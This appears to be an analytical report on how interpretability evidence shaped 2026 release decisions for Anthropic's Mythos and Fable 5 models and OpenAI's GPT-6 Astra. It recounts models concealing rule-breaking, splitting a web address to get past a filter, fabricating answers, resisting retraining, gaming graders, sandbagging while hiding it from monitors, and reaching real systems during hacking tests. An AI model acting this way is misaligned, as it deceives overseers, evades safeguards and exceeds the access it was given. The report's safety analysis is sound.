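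The model's written reasoning was enough to reveal the concealment. It was less clear whether the model had made the search too broad on purpose. No worrying internal features were active when it wrote the search, but features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic therefore concluded that the search was an accident, so the interpretability evidence partly cleared the model.

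In another case, the task banned macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used macros anyway and added a line declaring that it had used none. The line had no function, and a reader might have taken it for a leftover. The model's written reasoning never mentioned a checker. But researchers also used an activation verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words, and its output referred to a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers. Anthropic didn't test whether these hidden thoughts about a checker caused the model to add the line.

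Because of technical errors, Anthropic's training process scored Mythos 5's written reasoning in a small share of training episodes. Such scoring can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, even if it doesn't reflect what produces the model's actions. People who rely on Mythos 5's written reasoning therefore have a particular reason for caution.

By June, Anthropic was examining the model's internals much more often. It ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stage of Mythos 5's training, then had an AI investigator examine the suspicious ones with a natural language autoencoder. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't recognise, which the autoencoder's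 output described as a trick to get past the filter.

In another test, someone asked the model about an image that was missing. The model described the image in detail and gave no sign of doubt, while the autoencoder repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication. The answer alone shows only that the model was wrong. If the autoencoder is right, the model's activations already reflected that it was making the description up. Developers would then need to train it to admit that it had no image, and better image recognition wouldn't solve the problem.

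Anthropic warns that a description from the autoencoder shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on the idea. In one test, the model calmly refused to consent to retraining and said it would not resist through sabotage. The autoencoder's descriptions included "weighing sabotage" and portrayed the company as an enemy. But the conversation was about retraining and resistance, so the descriptions may only reflect that topic. The model engaged in no serious resistance or sabotage in the company's tests.

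### Counting unspoken suspicion

The most important interpretability finding about these models may be how often they suspected a test without saying so, because this affects how far anyone can trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic's headline figure for Mythos Preview was 29 per cent of test conversations, but the figure depends heavily on what one counts. Evaluation awareness, spoken or not, appeared in 7.6 per cent of the model's individual turns. Many tests consisted of several conversations, and a majority of these longer investigations contained some unspoken awareness. Some of them ended with a debriefing that openly discussed testing, which may have raised that proportion. In real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, the researchers found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

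To find out whether the suspicion mattered, researchers weakened it by steering an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. The ordinary tests had therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but even with steering it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

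For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared several measures of evaluation awareness: probes, the natural language autoencoder, and the model's answer when asked afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All of them gave suspicious scenarios higher scores than innocent ones, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations contained awareness. The company says that evaluation awareness may be several different things, or that some of the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

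The results for grader awareness differed even more. During Mythos 5's training, the autoencoder often found signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work, and the probes gave broadly similar results. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Anthropic couldn't measure grader awareness at all with sparse autoencoders. It says this may be because the features don't exist in those autoencoders or because researchers failed to interpret them.

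Sparse autoencoders, a leading tool, missed this fault, so a developer with only that tool could have reported finding no problem. Nobody had planted the fault, unlike those in most of the auditing games. The case also supports Hubinger's argument that reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough.

### What opened the way for Fable 5

Two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Claude Mythos 5 is the same network with fewer safeguards, and is available to selected partners.

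| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, the network behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a hacking test, out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.75 |
| Anthropic's judgement of its alignment | Best of any model it had released | Slightly weaker than Mythos Preview |
| White-box signs of unspoken test awareness and recognised rule-breaking | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough for the public | No | Yes, in Fable 5 |
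| General release | No | Yes, as Fable 5 |

Alignment findings alone would have given Anthropic more reason to release Mythos Preview than Fable 5. Fable 5 was better at hacking and slightly worse behaved, and its activations were no more reassuring. Anthropic had gained two months' experience with partners using a similar model, which may have made it more confident, but the biggest change was in the safeguards.

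Anthropic gives the same explanation in its launch announcement. In April it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it said it had them. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects either, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

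The announcement also reports tests of the safeguards. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. In the hacking test in the table, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

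Anthropic doesn't mention interpretability in its announcement of Fable 5. It cites an automated test of behaviour to support its claim that the model is well aligned. The announcement was the obvious place to use interpretability to win the public's trust in the model, if the company had wanted to.

White-box evidence did contribute to the release in a less visible way. Anthropic blocks harmful hacking requests in two stages, and the first is a probe that reads the model's activations in every conversation. When the probe flags something suspicious, a separate language model helps to decide whether to block the conversation. If the probe flags a share $r_1$ of attacks and the second stage blocks a share $r_2$ of those, the system blocks

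$$r_1 \times r_2$$

of all attacks. With invented rates of 98 and 95 per cent, it would block about 93 per cent. Even a perfect second stage couldn't stop the 2 per cent of attacks that the probe had missed, so the quality of the white-box evidence limits the whole system.

Interpretability therefore helped Anthropic release Fable 5, if a probe counts as interpretability. The probe made the model harder to misuse, which did not require anyone to understand how the model reasons about hacking. Anthropic could instead have had the second language model read every conversation, but that would have cost more, because the probe reuses activations that Fable 5 computes anyway. The probe probably made the release cheaper but was not necessary for it.

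The safeguards clearly sped up the release. Anthropic says it made them overcautious so that it could launch sooner, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Users got the weaker model for most biology questions, whether or not they meant any harm. They could see this restriction and complain about it, whereas someone who wrongly believes that interpretability has made a model safe doesn't notice a problem until something goes wrong.

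The government's export-control directive took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, three days after its launch, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. In September, after access resumed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which, like their predecessors, were one model with two levels of safeguards.

### Were the problems fixed or outweighed?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it used white-box findings to improve the models. In the cards for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the company says it sometimes fixed training problems it found by monitoring activations. It also expanded this monitoring, which for Mythos Preview had covered only periodic samples of the training transcripts.

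One case from Anthropic shows what such monitoring can catch. A training task required Mythos Preview to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution, so a grader looking only at the result would have approved it. As the model considered this plan, a feature linked to guilt and shame became active. Rewarding the solution might have taught the model to go ahead with actions it represented internally as wrong. A developer who notices this can fix the task before it does damage. Anthropic doesn't say whether it fixed this task or how many problems it fixed in total.

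Understanding a feature doesn't always tell developers how to fix the behaviour. In a case where Mythos Preview was hunting for passwords, researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the model usually refused to continue. When they weakened the feature, the model also stopped hunting, but because it didn't consider the idea at all. In some other cases, a moderate increase in a feature like this made bad behaviour more common and a large one made it rarer, so no simple rule about turning such features up or down would have worked.

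When Anthropic tried to find out how training had changed the model's misbehaviour, its researchers struggled to trace the changes to particular features. They had more success with a much simpler method. They searched the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, and in some cases found the cause in examples that had rewarded something very similar. The company also adjusted the training several times in response to the reckless incidents, which it had discovered by observing the model's behaviour. The improvement in the final version of Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence that interpretability helped.

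Grader awareness is the strongest evidence that Anthropic disclosed problems and went ahead with release anyway. In coding tasks where a model could exploit an AI grader, Mythos 5's grader awareness grew during training. When researchers weakened this awareness by steering, the model became less likely to advertise its own good conduct, declare that it was following instructions or present minor choices as judgement calls. It also earned a lower score from the grader. Training had apparently rewarded the model partly for describing its work in ways that raised its score.

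Anthropic did not change the training in direct response. It judged the effects mostly superficial and found little grader awareness when its staff used the model for real work. That is a reasonable argument for going ahead, but the evidence has two gaps. The researchers studied a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways. They also didn't test whether strengthening grader awareness would make the model cheat more, which they describe as the direct test of the more serious worry.

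Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem for the release. Anthropic concluded, mainly from three kinds of evidence, that this awareness probably had not undermined its overall assessment of Mythos 5. Staff had seen little new or frequent misbehaviour in early use. Some tests used the company's real code and working environments, and the model seemed to have trouble telling these tests apart from real use. And when researchers used steering and further training to make the model less suspicious, its behaviour didn't change dramatically.

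The second of these reasons fits only some of the measurements in the same card. On the probes, tests based on real coding sessions looked much like real use, but the natural language autoencoder and the follow-up question both showed markedly more evaluation awareness in those tests. The model may therefore have recognised them as tests more often than the risk assessment implies.

The steering results are also hard to interpret. For Mythos Preview, researchers had used a steering strength of 0.1, where 1 matches the average size of the model's activations in its middle layer. For Mythos 5 they used 0.01. The models and patterns differed, so the strengths aren't strictly comparable, but weaker steering gives less reason to expect a change in behaviour. Of the three patterns the researchers weakened, only one had a clear effect, with the model misbehaving more and mentioning tests less often.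 Some meaningless control patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, changed the misbehaviour score by a similar amount.

In this part of the assessment, interpretability provided assurance in the way critics describe. It showed that the model often suspected it was being tested, and then provided one of the reasons not to worry much about that. Anthropic probably would have released Fable 5 without the steering results, because it had other reasons for confidence and had released similar models before. Still, a reader who saw only the conclusion would trust it more than the experiment justifies.

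Anthropic did take some of these findings seriously as risks. It described the overall risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low" but higher than for any model before Mythos Preview. It expects evaluation awareness to matter more in future assessments.

One reason for this low estimate is governments' caution about new technology. When Anthropic considered whether a misaligned Fable 5 could undermine decisions in a major government, it counted that caution as a moderate protection, especially because AI models don't have a public reputation for being highly reliable. Distrust of AI is therefore part of the company's argument that its model is safe to release. If audits and interpretability improved that reputation faster than they improved the models, this protection would weaken. The critics' worry could come true this way without anyone acting in bad faith,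 but Anthropic gives no example of a government that has become less cautious for this reason.

Both readings are partly right. Anthropic appears to have fixed some narrow faults in training, and to have decided that evaluation awareness and grader awareness weren't serious enough to delay a release. That decision may have been correct, since Anthropic measured modest changes in behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the scaling policy's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would be easier to hold to account if it announced, before testing, which white-box results would stop a release.

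### The developer writes the cards

All of these findings come from Anthropic, which was deciding whether to sell the model. It is unusually frank about some of them, including the failed 24-hour review, which it could easily have left out. But it chose which tests to run, which transcripts to print and how to describe the results.

In an unusual check on itself, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare a draft of Mythos 5's alignment assessment with what staff had been saying, looking for misrepresentations and missing concerns. This could catch careless omissions, but it protects less well against deliberate ones because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. The instructions also allowed the company to keep competitively sensitive information out of the card.

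Outside testers examined parts of the model's behaviour, but behavioural tests can't confirm a claim about its activations. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research and broadly agreed with Anthropic that it could not yet do so reliably. But METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. An outside tester would need much deeper access to check the white-box findings, including access to the model's activations.

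Publishing a finding also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind, and the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* only briefly covers matters that had changed little since the cards for the previous three models. That is a sensible way to read such a document, but a problem may get less attention each time it reappears. This could happen with evaluation awareness even if the problem remains just as serious.

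The published record may also omit cases in which interpretability stopped a release. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. If the company had abandoned an earlier model because of something in its activations, it probably wouldn't have published a card, and people who saw only the cards for released models might conclude that such findings never mattered. A short delay could be just as hard to see, because a card needn't mention that the company had planned an earlier launch.

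Anthropic would have some reason to publicise such a refusal, since it would support the company's reputation for safety. It would also have reasons to stay quiet, because the announcement would reveal an expensive failure and might alarm customers using similar models.

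## Release decisions at other developers, and problems found after release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 without reporting any white-box evidence about whether the model was aligned. Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and reported a great deal of such evidence. This comparison covers only two companies, which differ in much besides interpretability, but it suggests that a leading developer can release a powerful model without examining its internals for signs of misalignment.

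### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI uses white-box evidence to guard against misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers can monitor Astra's activations as it writes an answer. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI introduced this system with an earlier generation of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and must retrain the classifiers for each model.

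Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking skill, so it needed strong safeguards. Besides using the classifiers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and limited the most sensitive capabilities to vetted users, so it is hard to tell whether the release depended on the classifiers.

OpenAI's evidence on alignment comes from Astra's behaviour and written reasoning. In one test, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, they replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff with each model. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret key without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

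Evaluation awareness weakens this evidence. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found such awareness in about half of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

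Astra's written reasoning also reveals less than Sol's. OpenAI used that reasoning to judge misbehaviour in the replayed tasks, so part of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If, to use invented rates, the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 and 57, a drop of 30 per cent instead of 53. Researchers could see whether a model attacked the planted shortcut without relying on its reasoning, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

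Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave the models odd rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. In one case, they asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly.

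This skill could help a model hide things. Researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to secretly underperform.

White-box evidence might help here, but OpenAI was still investigating ways to monitor activations for misalignment. It released Astra anyway because the model broke fewer restrictions than Sol in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the harder monitoring among the seven most important facts about the launch. But the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". Someone who read only that post would be more reassured than the tests justify, even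 though it doesn't mention interpretability.

The missing white-box evidence does not appear to have delayed Astra, though worries about alignment did slow OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". It is harder to tell whether OpenAI lost sales because of the missing evidence, since customers choosing between Astra and Claude also consider price and performance.

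OpenAI says it will not let monitoring of its models get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It names activation monitoring as one possible replacement for reading a model's reasoning. If OpenAI keeps to this, it might have to delay a future model until such a tool works, in which case better interpretability would speed the release. OpenAI had not published the limit when it released Astra, so outsiders can't yet tell how strict the condition is.

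### Google's thresholds and probes

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Google calls its approach to misalignment "exploratory". Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels (Samadi, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, 2026). The April 2026 update of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still begins by identifying the capabilities that could cause severe harm.

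If a developer releases a model because it isn't capable of severe harm, evidence about hidden motives matters little to the decision. Such evidence would matter more for a model that was capable of severe harm, because the developer would then be relying on the model not to cause it, as well as on outside safeguards.

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google uses white-box evidence from probes to screen for harmful requests with little compute. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that existing probes performed poorly on long inputs, but that an improved probe paired with a language model worked well and ran efficiently. The findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini.

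### What outsiders can check

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula reported that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with saying more than either about how its models compared with others.

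Simula's clearest example of a system card that made a model look better than the evidence justified came from behavioural testing. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this finding but gave it little prominence, placing it beneath a reassuring headline. A company can therefore create false assurance through what it chooses to emphasise, even when all the results are true and public.

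Samadi thinks a good release document lets an outsider follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard and the remaining risk. White-box findings are especially hard to follow this way because outsiders can't rerun the analyses on a closed model.

### Failures that pre-release tests missed

In 2026, developers found several serious problems that their tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Sheahan had warned that January, in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), that some failures appear only when a model is put to the full range of real uses.

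Developers disclosed worse failures in July. OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 gained access to a security company's live database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions.

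Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, even though the audit of Mythos 5 included extensive white-box work. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the network was real. White-box tools can't make up for a missing scenario, because they only read activations from the tests that are run. Anthropic didn't notice when its hacking tests did produce the behaviour. It found the cases later by searching transcripts, eventually about 481 million, for signs of internet access.

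An earlier choice about training probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on behavioural alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

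Newer models still take harmful actions in tests, though less often. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The newer model did so only after correctly stating that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better on a real network.

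### What interpretability added to the diagnosis

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

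| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning during the incident | Clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of actions |
| Separate copies of the model, shown the same material piece by piece | Judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Admitted possible real harm 13% of the time, or 27% when researchers called the question private |
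| Natural language autoencoder | Described the situation as real in 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning called it simulated |
| Template lens | Found signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the situation simulated, against 8.2% in comparison text |

The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps". Like the autoencoder, it gave some sign that the model had more doubt that the session was simulated than its reasoning showed. But the autoencoder's output can include fabricated details, and its 19 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a session that really was simulated. Anthropic calls the white-box results "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive on their own.

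A behavioural experiment was more informative. Researchers replayed the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, adding evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added evidence. Only unmistakable evidence made it abandon the original plan every time. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't explain its actions very well.

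The evidence for a second model, which Anthropic used only for research, was also thin. In 210 answers, this model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target but then continued with its task. The autoencoder described 10 of these answers as rationalisations. Researchers found no such signal in answers where the model stopped, but only 15 answers to the same question ended that way. If the signal were equally common in both groups, a sample of 15 would contain none about half the time.

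Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But one of the company's monitors, an AI system that looks for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning wrongly convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, a change that used no white-box evidence, the monitor flagged about half.

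Interpretability contributed little to the diagnosis, but the activations gave Anthropic another reason to doubt the July explanation, which had been the more comforting one. Interpretability therefore slightly strengthened the case for distrusting the model, whereas critics expect it to make companies and the public too confident.

### Distrust in November 2026

Anthropic's interpretability research did not prevent criticism of the company that autumn. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The organisers made two objections that a better understanding of Claude's activations would not resolve: that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

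The signers' distrust is weak evidence about how customers or legislators see Anthropic. Investors bought its shares in record amounts that same month. But some signers were safety researchers, who are among the people most likely to know about Anthropic's interpretability work, and they still distrusted the company.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff could have noticed this from the models' behaviour, without interpretability, although white-box findings may have added to their concern. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might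 slow down or hold models back.
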